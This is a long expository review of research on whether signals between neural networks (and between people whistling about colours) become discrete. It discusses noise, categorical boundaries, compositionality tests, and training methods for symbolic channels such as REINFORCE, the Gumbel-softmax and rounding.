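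Both tests depend on the same radius, however, and 0.5 may be too large for networks whose messages lie closer together. Merged clusters could explain the one poor score, 0.54. Suppose that four functions had their own clusters and the other six shared three clusters in pairs. In each pair, the function that gave the cluster its label would have an F1 of 0.67 and the other would have 0, so the average over all ten would be 0.60. With two functions alone and eight in pairs, it would be 0.47. The code could therefore separate all ten functions at a smaller scale, or it could confuse some of them. Running DBSCAN at several radii would distinguish these cases, but the averaging test can't, because the average of a merged cluster may fall between two groups of messages and mean nothing to the receiver.

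DBSCAN would break a wide cloud of messages into fragments if its radius were too small, and the score could then be high even with many more than ten clusters. This is unlikely for the trained network whose messages are plotted, since the groups are visible in the plot.

### Sharp boundaries

Lan and colleagues also varied the message along the straight line through the messages for two functions, and recorded how often the receiver's output was correct for each function. Each function's region had fairly sharp boundaries, which were sharpest between the two messages. Accuracy fell more gradually on the far side of each message, away from the other cluster, as one would expect if each region extends until it meets another.

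The published curves come from one type of network, trained on strict, non-shared contexts. They are based on scoring each output as right or wrong, which tends to make a gradual change look more abrupt. The curves are good evidence of a stepwise response but incomplete evidence of categorical perception. Cacioli lists three signs of categorical perception: a sharp switch in labelling, a peak in discrimination at the boundary, and a stretching of the perceptual space there. The interpolation experiment corresponds to the labelling task, and Lan and colleagues left the discrimination test for later work.

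A researcher could run that test by adding noise to pairs of messages and training a separate network, which has never played the game, to tell the messages apart using the activations in the receiver's first layer. This would be more independent of the interpolation than measuring how much the receiver's output changes when the message changes slightly. That change would be largest at the boundary, but it is the slope of the curve that the interpolation has already produced, so measuring it would count the same result twice.

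### Two tests for compositionality

The title of the paper mentions compositional signals, but the researchers found none. They looked for a pattern familiar from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language-processing networks assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". In the Extremity Game, the corresponding pattern for two properties *i* and *j* would be

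*M*(*c*, most *i*) = *M*(*c*, most *j*) − *M*(*c*, least *j*) + *M*(*c*, least *i*)

where *M*(*c*, *f*) is the sender's message for function *f* in context *c*. If the step from "least" to "most" is the same for every property, then the step from "lightest" to "darkest", added to the message for "smallest", should give the message for "largest". The researchers calculated the right-hand side for 100 contexts and gave the result to the receiver. Accuracy fell to around chance.

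Addition is only one way of combining parts, so they tried a more flexible test by training another network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to predict the message for "most *i*" from the other three. They left one property out of the training and then used the network to predict that property's "most" message. If the code had followed any regular rule that this network could learn, the prediction should have worked for the missing property too, but accuracy again fell to around chance.

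The failure of the addition test is convincing, and a plane has enough room for an additive code. For example, the five "least" messages could sit at (1, 0) through (5, 0), with the five "most" messages directly above them at (1, 1) through (5, 1). But nothing in the training rewards this arrangement. The ten functions could occupy those ten places in 3,628,800 different orders, and only 240 of them satisfy the equation. If the receiver could learn every order equally well, an additive code would turn up about once in 15,000 runs.

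The one-hot input adds to the problem because it places "largest" as far from "smallest" as from "darkest", so it contains no information about which functions concern the same property. The sender could only learn this indirectly, through the receiver's errors. A sender that received the property and the direction as separate inputs might well produce a different code.

The flexible test is weaker evidence, because four properties give only twelve combinations of *i* and *j* to learn from and four different "most" messages to predict. Extra contexts add little, because all the messages for a function lie close together. A network of that size can memorise twelve examples without finding the rule behind them, so the test might have failed even on a perfectly regular code. Running it on an artificial code, such as the two rows of five points, would show whether it can detect compositionality.

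In the original game, the alphabet alone did not produce compositional messages either. Steinert-Threlkeld compared two receivers, both trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely if they lead to success. The basic receiver saw all the objects and both symbols at once. With two properties, it succeeded in 98.5 per cent of games, but the sender's messages for the most and the least of a property differed in both symbols, so neither symbol stood for the property. Steinert-Threlkeld argues that this happens because the largest and smallest objects tend to be further apart than other pairs, which favours making their messages as different as possible.

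The other receiver used the first symbol to select one property, and then saw only that property of the objects when it read the second symbol. With this receiver, the symbols divided the work as intended. It succeeded in 96.4 per cent of games with two properties, but in only 70 per cent with three, where some runs got stuck in poor codes. As Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledges, the division of labour came largely from the receiver's design. The receiver in the continuous version had no such mechanism, so the continuous channel may not be what prevented a compositional code there.

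### Were the meanings discrete already?

The sender has exactly ten things to communicate, and it receives each as a separate on/off input. Ten clusters of messages may therefore show only that the network passed on the categories it was given. This is the most serious objection to calling the discreteness spontaneous.

In the non-shared setting, the objection can nearly be proved, because the receiver's objects are independent of the sender's. For any receiver and function, some message minimizes the average error over all the sets of objects the receiver might face, and that message does not depend on the sender's objects. An ideal sender would ignore its own objects and send one fixed point for each of the ten functions. (If two points were equally good, it might use both, but it would gain nothing.) Tight clusters are therefore the expected result of successful training.

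The clusters need not have been in the input from the start. Fifty of the sender's 60 inputs are continuous, and at first they dominate. If property values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, as they were in the original game before Steinert-Threlkeld selected suitable contexts, two random sets of ten objects are typically about 5.8 apart in the input space, while two functions are only 1.4 apart. An untrained network's messages therefore tend to vary more with the objects than with the function, and the plot of them shows no clear groups. Training had to remove the influence of the continuous inputs and amplify that of the other ten.

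The shared setting offers better evidence against the objection. There the sender could have used its two numbers to describe the target, a point in a continuous space of properties, but the averaging test indicates that the networks' signals identified the rule instead. So the networks used a discrete code even though a continuous one was available, at least where the discrete one was simple and sufficient. This experiment can't show whether they would form their own categories if no ready-made ones were available.

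The result is still useful, because researchers had mostly assumed that a discrete code needs a discrete channel, and with it either reinforcement learning or some way of smoothing the symbols during training. Lan and colleagues needed none of these. They add that most experiments with signalling networks meet the conditions for their result. The objection supports this claim, since most such experiments are about things that already come in categories, such as shapes and named colours. If discrete meanings are enough to make signals discrete, the symbols in those experiments may often be unnecessary. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) makes the related point that one message per class solves the game when the receiver only has to identify a class.

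### Later experiments

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published, and few researchers have even used a similar channel. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) lists fifteen experiments with neural networks from 2017 to 2022 and marks only one of the channels as continuous. Even a channel that seems continuous can carry messages built from discrete units. Eloff, Räsänen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication*, trained a speaker and a listener to communicate by sound, with background noise and the echoes of real rooms. But the speaker composed its utterances from a fixed set of speech sounds, by default five vowels, which a speech synthesiser turned into the continuous signal that the listener received.

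*The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (Mihai, Weber and Franzon, 2026) describes the most closely related experiment. A sender saw a picture of one to five dots, and a receiver had to use the sender's message to find the picture with the same number of dots among pictures with other numbers. In one version the sender wrote a string of symbols, and in the other it drew a fixed number of straight lines on a blank canvas. The lines could go anywhere, so the drawings formed a continuous message space. Over three seeds, the agents in both versions settled on a separate signal for each number, with no parts that recurred across signals. The drawings also varied with how widely the dots were spread, so they kept some continuous information.

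When the networks were given a number larger than any in training, the sender typically reused the string for the largest training number, or drew nearly the same sketch for every number beyond it. This looks like a category extending to cover nearby meanings, as in the gradual decline on the far side of a message in the Extremity Game. But the meanings were again discrete, since every picture had a whole number of dots. Mihai and colleagues also grouped the sketches by clustering before measuring how precisely a sketch identified a number, so this measure assumes discreteness.

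In a game about photographs, by contrast, the messages did not become discrete. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) added small trainable layers to existing image-recognition networks. The sender saw a photograph and sent a vector of 16 or 64 numbers, and the receiver had to find the photograph among 64 candidates. With 64 numbers, accuracy was above 98 per cent. When the researchers rounded every number in the message to 0 or 1, accuracy fell almost to the chance level of 1.6 per cent. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowered accuracy by 22 per cent. They concluded that the messages were "genuinely dense" and that very small changes could make the receiver choose another picture.

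The rounding result doesn't rule out clusters, because clusters need not lie near zeros and ones. Rounding both coordinates of the weekday code in the same way would merge its seven clusters, one of them at (1, 0), into four. The noise result depends on the scale of the messages. In a more telling test, the researchers made all the candidates members of one class, so that the receiver had to tell one magpie from 31 others. It still found the right one in 36 to 49 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent by chance. The messages therefore carried a good deal of detail within categories, and the receivers could use it.

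This is the pattern the objection predicts. The signals form a few groups when there are ten rules or five numbers to convey, and they carry fine distinctions when there are thousands of different photographs. The comparison isn't controlled, because the games also differ in message size, networks and number of candidates. But it counts against the idea that networks make their signals discrete whatever the task.

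A function game could test this directly with a small change. Take objects with only two properties, size and darkness, and let the function be an angle θ. The target is the object with the highest value of

cos θ × size + sin θ × darkness

At 0 degrees the target is the largest object, at 90 the darkest, at 180 the smallest and at 270 the lightest. The four functions of the ordinary Extremity Game are four points on a circle, with gaps between them because the game uses only those four. If the sender instead received θ as a point on the circle, with every angle equally likely, the input would have no categories. For any one set of objects the target would still switch abruptly at certain angles, but those angles would differ from set to set, so no division of the circle would be better than another. Any clusters in the messages would then have to come from the networks or the channel. *Communications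 that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (Shibata, 2017) describes a broadly similar experiment from 2005, before the Extremity Game, in which a sender reported a position on a ring. Its signals became almost binary only when noise was added to them.

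## When do signals about a continuous world break into categories?

The networks in the function game had ten rules to convey, so their ten clusters of signals may only have copied divisions already in the input. Hues and positions have no such divisions, so a sender could convey them over a continuous channel by varying its signal gradually. Noise is the usual explanation for why it might use a few separate signals instead.

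### Signals that a listener can mishear

Suppose a signal is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts it. The listener assumes that the speaker meant the permitted signal nearest to the one that arrives. If the permitted signals are 0 and 1, the listener makes a mistake only when the noise shifts the signal by more than 0.5, or five standard deviations, towards the other signal, which happens about once in 3.5 million messages. With eight evenly spaced signals, a shift of just over 0.071 towards a neighbour is enough. The listener misreads the two end signals, which have one neighbour each, 24 per cent of the time and the other six, which have two, 48 per cent of the time, an average of 42 per cent across the eight signals.

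Eight signals can also name more things than two, so the error rate alone doesn't settle which code is better. Plotkin and Nowak (2000), in *Language Evolution and Information Theory*, score a language by the number of objects it can convey, weighting each by the chance that the listener identifies it correctly. For *n* evenly spaced signals on this line, the score is

*F*(*n*) = *n* − 2(*n* − 1) *Q*(1 / (2(*n* − 1)σ))

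where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that the noise exceeds *z* standard deviations in one direction. Two signals score 2.0, four score 3.7, eight score 4.7 and sixteen score 4.9. However many signals the speaker adds, the score never passes 5.

Nowak, Krakauer and Dress (1999) named this ceiling in *An error limit for the evolution of language*. They concluded that evolution favours a small number of signals for a few valuable concepts. Plotkin and Nowak cite a proof that a ceiling exists for any bounded space of signals in which nearby signals are easier to confuse.

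Speakers can overcome the limit by combining signals into words. Three signals in a row, each either 0 or 1, make eight possible words, and the listener mistakes fewer than one word in a million. The extra length explains only part of this accuracy, because if the speaker instead sent one of the eight evenly spaced signals three times and the listener averaged the signals received, 19 per cent of messages would still go wrong. Plotkin and Nowak use a theorem by Claude Shannon to show that the score can grow exponentially with word length.

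Bart de Boer's vowel simulations (2000) use a similar idea. His agents learned vowels by imitating one another, and vowels that sound too alike are hard to imitate reliably. But Lieck and Rohrmeier (2021) point out in *Discretisation and continuity* that these agents stored their vowels as separate prototypes from the start. The simulations could therefore explain how many vowels a system has and where they lie, but not why there are separate vowels at all. Nowak's models have a similar gap, because the objects in them are already separate.

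### When a near miss is good enough

When the meaning is continuous, the listener can be slightly wrong. Suppose the speaker wants to convey a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A speaker with two or eight signals divides the range into that many equal parts, and the listener answers with the middle of one part. A speaker with a sliding scale sends the number itself, and the listener makes the best guess that the noise allows. The typical error here is the root mean square distance between the number and the answer.

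| Code | Signals misheard, σ = 0.1 | Typical error, σ = 0.1 | Signals misheard, σ = 0.2 | Typical error, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals | almost none | 0.144 | 0.6% | 0.150 |
| Eight signals | 42% | 0.095 | 63% | 0.160 |
| Sliding scale | – | 0.091 | – | 0.160 |

At the lower noise level, the eight-signal code does much better than the two-signal code even though the listener mishears 42 per cent of its signals, because most misheard signals are mistaken for neighbours with similar meanings. The sliding scale does slightly better than the eight-signal code. The two-signal code does best only at the higher noise level, and only by a narrow margin. Noise is therefore a strong reason to use a few well-separated signals if near misses count as failures, but a weak one otherwise, unless the noise is heavy.

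A speaker with a finite list of words has to divide a continuous range of meanings, with or without noise. Bauch (2024), in *Effects of noise on the grammar of languages*, shows that when the loss is the squared error, the best code divides the range into convex regions with sharp borders. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) In one example, the range runs from −½ to ½ and there are two words, which the listener confuses with probability *p*. The speaker should use one word for each half, and the listener should answer ±¼(1 − 2*p*), which gets closer to the middle as the noise increases. If the words meant "near the middle" and "far from the middle", the listener's best answer to both would be 0, and the message would be useless. In this model, the finite list creates the categories, and noise changes how the speaker should use them.

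### Agents that learned with and without noise

In Shibata's 2005 ring experiment, the sender could not move but had 30 sensors, each of which responded when the receiver was in a particular part of the ring. The sender sent two continuous signals, one after the other, and the receiver then moved. Both agents got a reward if the receiver reached a goal area near the sender without overshooting. Each agent had its own recurrent network, which carries activations over from one time step to the next, and learned from the reward alone.

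When the agents trained without noise, the receiver learned to reach the goal in one step from anywhere on the ring. The signals varied irregularly with its location, and the code worked poorly when noise was added. When the agents trained with noise, the two signals were almost binary and together made four messages, one for each of four areas of the ring.

This is good evidence that noise can produce categories, although Shibata judged the change from plots of the signals against location and didn't measure clustering or count how many runs had the same outcome. The reward probably mattered too. The receiver needed only approximate information about its location, and stopping just outside the goal earned no more reward than stopping on the far side of the ring. A few well-separated signals should do best under these conditions. Shibata doubts that noise alone can explain why language is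 discrete.

### Two causes that need no categories in the world

Lieck and Rohrmeier simulated two agents playing a game that rewarded near misses. Meanings and signals were both points on a line from 0 to 1. One agent chose a signal for its meaning, noise shifted the signal, and the other agent chose a meaning in response. A miss of 0.1 earned 88 per cent of the maximum reward, while a miss of 0.5 earned 4 per cent. The agents learned by regression rather than with neural networks. After every 10,000 messages, each agent fitted a smooth surface to its results to estimate the reward for every pairing of signal and meaning, and then favoured the pairings with higher estimates.

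Lieck and Rohrmeier looked for categories by asking which signals would work. They call a signal permissible for a meaning if only a small share of all signals, such as 10 per cent, would earn a higher expected reward for that meaning. A symbol is then an unbroken stretch of signals that are permissible for some meanings, separated from any other symbol by unusable signals. This definition is close to clustered occupancy, but it depends on which signals would succeed rather than which ones the agents send. Meaning can also vary continuously within a symbol, as when a speaker stretches the word "very" to make it stronger.

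*Discretisation and Continuity* (Lieck, Wall and Rohrmeier, 2021), a shorter account of the same work, names two central causes of discretisation: "sub-optimal signalling conventions" and a "topological mismatch" between signals and meanings.

A sub-optimal convention is a poor code that the agents can't easily leave. The best code here is a single sliding scale, but some pairs ended up with a scale broken into two pieces. For example, a pair talking about temperature might use signals from 0.25 to 1 for a smooth range from freezing to warm, but signals near 0 for "hot". If the agents stop using the signals near 0, they can no longer express "hot". If they extend the main scale over those signals, each of those signals will have two very different meanings. Every gradual route to the better code makes communication worse for a while, so the break persists.

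Lieck and Rohrmeier ran 150 simulations in each of four noise conditions. They expected more noise to make such breaks rarer, and it did. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the agents moved most reliably towards a single scale, although their choices stayed imprecise. At 0.05, many pairs got stuck in broken codes. Starting with heavy noise and gradually reducing it worked best, failing in only four runs. Lieck and Rohrmeier report that Zuidema and Westermann had found the same pattern in 2003, in simulations with finite sets of signals and meanings.

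This is the opposite of Shibata's result, but the reward can explain the difference. On a single scale, noise turns a meaning into a similar one, so the agents still receive most of the reward. At a break, two very different meanings lie side by side, so a small shift can cause a serious misunderstanding. Heavy noise exposes these misunderstandings early, before the agents have settled on a code. If the break survives, the agents learn to leave a gap around it, and more noise requires a wider gap. Noise therefore made breaks less common in these simulations but widened the gaps at those that remained.

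A topological mismatch arises when signals and meanings have different shapes. In one simulation, the signals formed a circle and the meanings a line. If the line of meanings filled the whole circle, its two ends would meet, and a little noise could turn one extreme into the other. The agents left a gap between the ends, which was the best they could do on a circle. By Lieck and Rohrmeier's own definition, the rest of the circle is a single symbol with continuous variation inside it. The simulation therefore explains why some signals go unused, but its agents did not divide the meanings into two or more categories. The reverse case, with circular meanings and a line of signals, would not require a gap, because both ends of the line can stand for the same meaning.

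Lieck and Rohrmeier also tested a world whose meanings lay on two separate lines, and the agents developed one symbol for each line. When both lines were equally common, the symbols took up equal shares of the signals. When one line accounted for 70 per cent of the meanings, its symbol took up about 70 per cent of the signals, and the symbol for the other line no longer showed where on that line a meaning was, only that it was on it. A rare group of meanings can thus end up with something like an ordinary word. The researchers have no firm explanation for this and don't know whether the change is gradual or sudden.

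### Noise when the sounds are already fixed

Eloff and colleagues trained networks to communicate by sound, and their experiment shows how noise affects a code whose units already exist. It can't show whether noise creates categories, because the speaker had a fixed set of vowels and the meanings were also discrete, with four attributes that each had five possible values. The researchers compared a pair of networks trained with background noise and room echoes with a pair trained on bare symbols. In the test, both pairs communicated through the noisy channel, and the same speech recogniser turned their sounds back into symbols.

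With up to five vowels per message, the pair that had trained with noise conveyed 73 per cent of the attributes correctly, against 65 per cent for the other pair. With up to eight vowels, the figures were 68 and 56 per cent. Longer messages give noise more chances to destroy a sound, and the speaker that had trained with noise partly made up for this by repeating itself. Its messages contained 2.7 repeated pairs of vowels on average, against 1.6 for the other speaker, though its published count of repeated single vowels was lower (2.9 against 3.2). *Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication* (Eloff, 2023) lists as future work a speaker with continuous output, which would have to develop any vowels it needed.

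### People whistling about colours

Chen and colleagues tested people instead of simulated agents. Participants first learned five whistled signals, each for a different colour. They then played in pairs, taking turns using an on-screen slide whistle to describe 40 equally bright hues from around the colour wheel. The listener chose a hue on the wheel, and a closer guess earned a larger bonus. Twenty-five pairs finished the game.

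The researchers compared whistles by the shape of their pitch curves, ignoring timing. They measured discreteness with a clustering algorithm related to DBSCAN, which found between one and seven clusters per person, most often five, and with the Hopkins statistic, which averaged 0.75. The Hopkins statistic compares the distances between neighbouring signals with the distances from random points to the nearest signal. It is about 0.5 for randomly scattered signals and close to 1 for tightly clustered ones.

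The Hopkins result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistic also rises when signals lie along a curve. Forty signals spaced evenly around a circle would score about 0.66 despite having no clusters, if the random points came from the smallest square enclosing the circle. The clustering result is more convincing, but people usually grouped their whistles around the five they had learned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have encouraged clusters and that they can't tell whether discreteness would have emerged from scratch.

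They also measured systematicity, the degree to which similar whistles stood for similar colours. The five original whistles were not systematic, but 46 of the 50 participants ended with codes that were more systematic than chance. Participants made up intermediate whistles for intermediate colours. Some reported blending the whistles for red and yellow to describe orange, or changing a whistle's length to show how far the target was from the whistle's usual colour. Systematicity is therefore more likely to have emerged during the game.

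People with more discrete codes communicated better. Communication scores correlated with the Hopkins statistic (0.42) and the number of clusters (0.50), but more strongly with systematicity (0.73). When Chen and colleagues put these measures into one regression, together with how well people had learned the original whistles and how closely the partners' whistles matched, only systematicity and the match between partners still predicted success.

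Discreteness may still have helped. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.40 for the effect of the number of clusters, and 0.08 to 0.76 for the effect of systematicity. These intervals overlap too much to establish that systematicity mattered more. The measures also overlap, as Chen and colleagues note, because a code that groups similar colours under similar whistles counts as both discrete and fairly systematic. Because the two members of a pair share their successes and failures, the 50 participants provide less evidence than 50 independent observations would.

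Chen and colleagues suggest that discreteness may serve other needs, such as making a code easier to learn and remember. That is plausible for people who have to reproduce whistles from memory, but the experiment did not vary how much they had to remember.

### Does discreteness emerge because it helps?

These experiments differ in what they rewarded and how they looked for categories, as well as in their results.

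| Experiment | Pressure | Reward for a near miss | Separate signals | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shibata | Noise | None outside the goal | Four messages | Plots of signals |
| Lieck and Rohrmeier, line to line | Noise | High | Breaks rarer with more noise | Average reward, maps of learning, permissible signals |
| Lieck and Rohrmeier, circle to line | Mismatched shapes | High | One gap, one symbol | Permissible signals |
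| Lieck and Rohrmeier, two lines | Meanings in two groups | High | Two symbols | Permissible signals |
| Eloff and colleagues | Noise | None within an attribute | Built in | Accuracy, repeated vowels |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy, after learning five whistles | High | Most often five clusters | Clustering, Hopkins statistic |

Better communication does not explain every case in which signals become discrete. In the line-to-line simulations, agents communicated less well with a broken code than with an unbroken one, and the broken code survived only because they could not improve it gradually. The explanation fits Shibata's agents best, because their binary code worked in noise and their irregular one did not. Whether it applies to Chen's participants is an open question.

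The comparison also suggests that the reward for a near miss determines whether noise creates categories or prevents them. The evidence is indirect, because Shibata's agents also differed from Lieck and Rohrmeier's in their learning method and number of signals. One could test this in Lieck and Rohrmeier's simulation by reducing only the width of the reward, from 0.2 to 0.02. A miss of 0.1 would then earn almost nothing, and heavier noise should favour a few separate signals over a single scale.

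## How are networks trained to send symbols, and what does it cost?

A sender that picks symbols from a fixed list can't learn by ordinary backpropagation, which calculates how the receiver's error would change if each of the sender's weights changed slightly. Suppose a sender gives the symbols A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and always sends the most probable one. If a small change in its weights raises B's probability to 0.31, the sender still sends A, so the receiver's error stays the same. The derivative is therefore zero, even if B would have been the right symbol. At the point where B overtakes A, the message changes abruptly and no derivative exists.

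### Learning from rewards

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, does without a derivative through the symbol. The sender draws a symbol *m* at random according to its probabilities, the receiver acts, and both get a reward *R*. The sender then moves its weights θ in the direction

(*R* − *b*) ∇_θ log π(*m*)

Here π(*m*) is the probability that the sender gave to *m*, ∇_θ is the derivative with respect to the weights, and *b* is a baseline, often the average of recent rewards. Training makes the symbol more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

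Suppose the baseline is 0 and only B earns a reward, of 1. In the 30 per cent of rounds in which the sender chooses B, the rule raises B's score, its input to the softmax, by 0.7 and lowers A's by 0.6 and C's by 0.1, all multiplied by the learning rate. In the other 70 per cent of rounds nothing changes. The average change to B's score is an increase of 0.21 times the learning rate, which is in the right direction, but the change in any single round can be far from that average. If a new sender chooses evenly among 100 symbols and only one of them earns a reward, its scores change in only one round in a hundred on average. With a baseline above 0, failed rounds change the scores too, though each failure counts against only one symbol.

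With REINFORCE, the channel is discrete in both training and use. According to *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Havrylov and Titov found in 2017 that the Gumbel-softmax learned much faster than REINFORCE and produced more effective codes.

### Softening the symbol

With the Gumbel-softmax, the sender transmits a mixture of all the symbols during training. For each symbol *i* it draws a random number *u_i* between 0 and 1, converts it into noise *g_i* = −log(−log *u_i*), and calculates

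*y_i* = exp((log π_*i* + *g_i*) / τ) / Σ_*j* exp((log π_*j* + *g_j*) / τ)

The list of *y* values is the message, and τ is the temperature. With this type of noise, the symbol with the largest log π_*i* + *g_i* is A, B or C with exactly the probabilities the sender gave them. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, derivatives can pass through the formula to the weights.

Take the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, and suppose the random draws are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The noise is then −0.19, 1.03 and 0.37, and the sums are −0.70, −0.17 and −1.94. B has the largest sum, so B would be the symbol in this round. The message depends on the temperature:

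| Temperature | A | B | C | Change in B's entry per unit change in log π_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.567 | 0.097 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.384 | 0.270 | 0.05 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the message is almost a pure symbol, but training becomes erratic. The derivative is usually tiny, as it is here, but it would be 2.5 if A and B were tied, ten times the largest value possible at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5 training is smoother, but the receiver adapts to blends that it will never receive after training.

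The channel is continuous during training, when the sender transmits mixtures of symbols, and becomes discrete once training ends and the sender switches to pure symbols. A pair of networks can come to rely on the exact proportions of the mixture, which are lost in the switch.

### Going forward with the symbol and back without it

The straight-through estimator removes that mismatch by making the channel discrete in training as well as in use. The receiver gets the pure symbol, (0, 1, 0) in the example, but the training procedure calculates the sender's correction as if the message had been the smooth mixture. Because the receiver never got that mixture, the correction may point the wrong way.

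The same trick works for rounding. In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov let the sender produce a vector, rescale its entries to lie between 0 and 1, and round each entry *r* to a multiple of a step *S*:

*r̂* = *S* × Int(*r* / *S*), where *S* = 1 / (alphabet size)

With an alphabet of ten, 0.34 rounds to 0.3. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but the straight-through estimator treats the slope as 1. If the receiver would do better with 0.4, training gradually raises the sender's unrounded number from 0.34. The message stays at 0.3 until that number passes 0.35, then changes to 0.4. Engineers can also train with unrounded numbers and make the channel discrete only afterwards, by rounding.

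A codebook rounds the whole vector at once. The network keeps a learned list of vectors and replaces the sender's vector *z* with the nearest entry, *w*. If *z* is (0.9, 0.2) and the entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the receiver gets (1, 0). Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, add this term to the training error:

‖sg[*z*] − *w*‖² + β‖*z* − sg[*w*]‖²

The "stop-gradient" sg[·] means that whatever is inside the brackets is treated as fixed during training, so the first part moves the codebook entry towards the sender's vector, and the second moves the sender's vector towards the entry. The receiver's error reaches the sender through the straight-through estimator, so this channel too is discrete in both training and use.

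Codebooks can be hard to train because the network has to reduce the codebook error and the game error together. In one *CTD* game about objects with five attributes, networks trained from scratch reached 25 per cent accuracy. Networks that had first learned their codebook in a simpler game, about one attribute at a time, reached 100 per cent. Training first on the simpler game did not help senders that used rounding or the Gumbel-softmax.

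### How much accuracy do symbols cost?

In their earlier paper, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov noted that networks performed worse as the channel became more discrete. They proposed rounding as the remedy and tested it in four games. In the first three, the receiver had to find the sender's target among many candidates: objects with four attributes of ten values each, photographs, or customers' questions to a bank. In the fourth, the sender saw a customer's question and the receiver had to pick its topic from 77. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the largest number of candidates, averaged over three seeds. The continuous and rounded messages each have 100 numbers, and the rounded ones use an alphabet of ten symbols.

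| Game | Candidates | Continuous | Rounded | Gumbel-softmax, one symbol | Gumbel-softmax, six symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10,000 | 99.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Photographs | 100 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Questions | 77 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Topics | 77 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 25.8 | 46.0 |

Rounding did not reduce accuracy, while the Gumbel-softmax performed badly. But the rounded messages also had far more capacity. Each could take 10^100 forms, while a single Gumbel-softmax symbol in the object game could take only 100. With 100 symbols for 10,000 objects, even a perfect pair of networks could be right only 1 per cent of the time, so the 0.8 per cent in the table is close to the maximum.

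The Gumbel-softmax senders in these experiments had trouble learning as well as too few symbols, despite an extensive search for good settings. With 100 candidates instead of 10,000, a perfect pair with 100 equally common symbols would be right about 63 per cent of the time, but the trained pairs reached only 18 per cent. The topics game gives a fairer comparison because 77 messages are enough, so neither version of the Gumbel-softmax was short of symbols. Rounded messages of ten numbers with only two values each, or 1,024 possible messages, still reached 91 per cent, while six Gumbel-softmax symbols allowed a million messages and reached 46 per cent. Using the straight-through version made the Gumbel-softmax senders worse.

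The drawbacks of training networks to send symbols come mostly from the training method and the size of the alphabet, and a finite alphabet need not cause any. The rounded code is discrete only in a weak sense, though. A vector of 100 numbers, each rounded to a tenth, can still behave like a continuous scale, as the rounding thermometer did. In the topics game, the rounded senders that used one word of 100 numbers sent a different message for each of the 1,042 questions, although 77 messages would have been enough, so no message stood for a whole topic.

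Coarse rounding works best if the networks train with it. In the object game with 50-number messages, two values per number were enough for the best accuracy when the researchers rounded during training. When they rounded only after training, they needed more than four values per number. This may partly explain why accuracy collapsed when Mahaut and colleagues rounded their photograph messages to 0 or 1 after training.

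### Symbols that can be similar

One-hot symbols are also all equally far apart, so a listener cannot guess what a new one means. Accuracy figures like these don't measure that disadvantage. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) raise it as an objection to one-hot messages in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*. The one-hot inputs in the Extremity Game had the same problem, because they did not show which functions were related.

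In one design, the sender chooses a symbol using the Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimator, which gives a one-hot vector. Multiplying this vector by a learned table with one row per symbol selects the chosen symbol's row, which is sent to the listener. The sender has a finite alphabet both in training and in use, but training can move the rows of symbols with similar meanings closer together.

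Tucker and colleagues concede that one-hot symbols are the best choice when there are as many symbols as numbers in the message, each number is between 0 and 1, all symbols are equally common, all mistakes are equally bad, and the noise on every number has the same normal distribution. But one-hot symbols don't seem to be the best choice even then. The four one-hot vectors of length four are all √2 apart. The vectors (0,0,0,0), (0,1,1,0), (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,1) meet the same conditions, but only two of their six pairs are √2 apart and the other four are √3 apart, so noise is less likely to confuse them.

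In their main experiments, a speaker knew which landmark was the target and a listener had to move there. The reward was more negative the further away the listener was. The table gives the median over five runs:

| Task | Numbers per message | Noise level | Learned rows | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 9 | 0.9 | −124 | −201 |
| Three landmarks, one of them rare | 9 | 0.9 | −100 | −136 |
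| Nine landmarks | 3 | 0 | −60 | −96 |
| Nine landmarks | 9 | 0 | −65 | −66 |
| Nine landmarks | 9 | 0.5 | −100 | −132 |

Without noise, the two methods tied when messages had enough numbers for nine one-hot symbols. With three numbers per message, the one-hot speaker had only three symbols for nine landmarks. The learned rows did better with noise. The landmarks stood in three groups, and the symbols for landmarks in the same group moved close together, so a misheard symbol usually sent the listener somewhere near the right landmark.

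In another task, where the target could be anywhere, using symbols did lower scores. Agents with five symbols scored about −112 with one-hot vectors and −114 with learned rows, compared with −98 for agents that could send any vector. Tucker and colleagues then gave the listener blends of two learned symbols, which it had never received in training, and it often went to a place between the two that the symbols stood for. So although the code had a finite alphabet, the listener did not respond in steps, at least in those cases. The receivers of Lan and colleagues, by contrast, switched fairly abruptly between messages even though nothing restricted the channel.

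People could also make some use of the similarity between symbols. After agents had learned symbols for ten kinds of image, participants saw eight of the symbols as labelled points on a plane. They then saw an unlabelled ninth point and chose which of two pictures it meant. They were right 70 per cent of the time. One picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so they only had to see which group the point was nearer to. The agents had also been penalised only lightly for confusing two animals, which encouraged the grouping.

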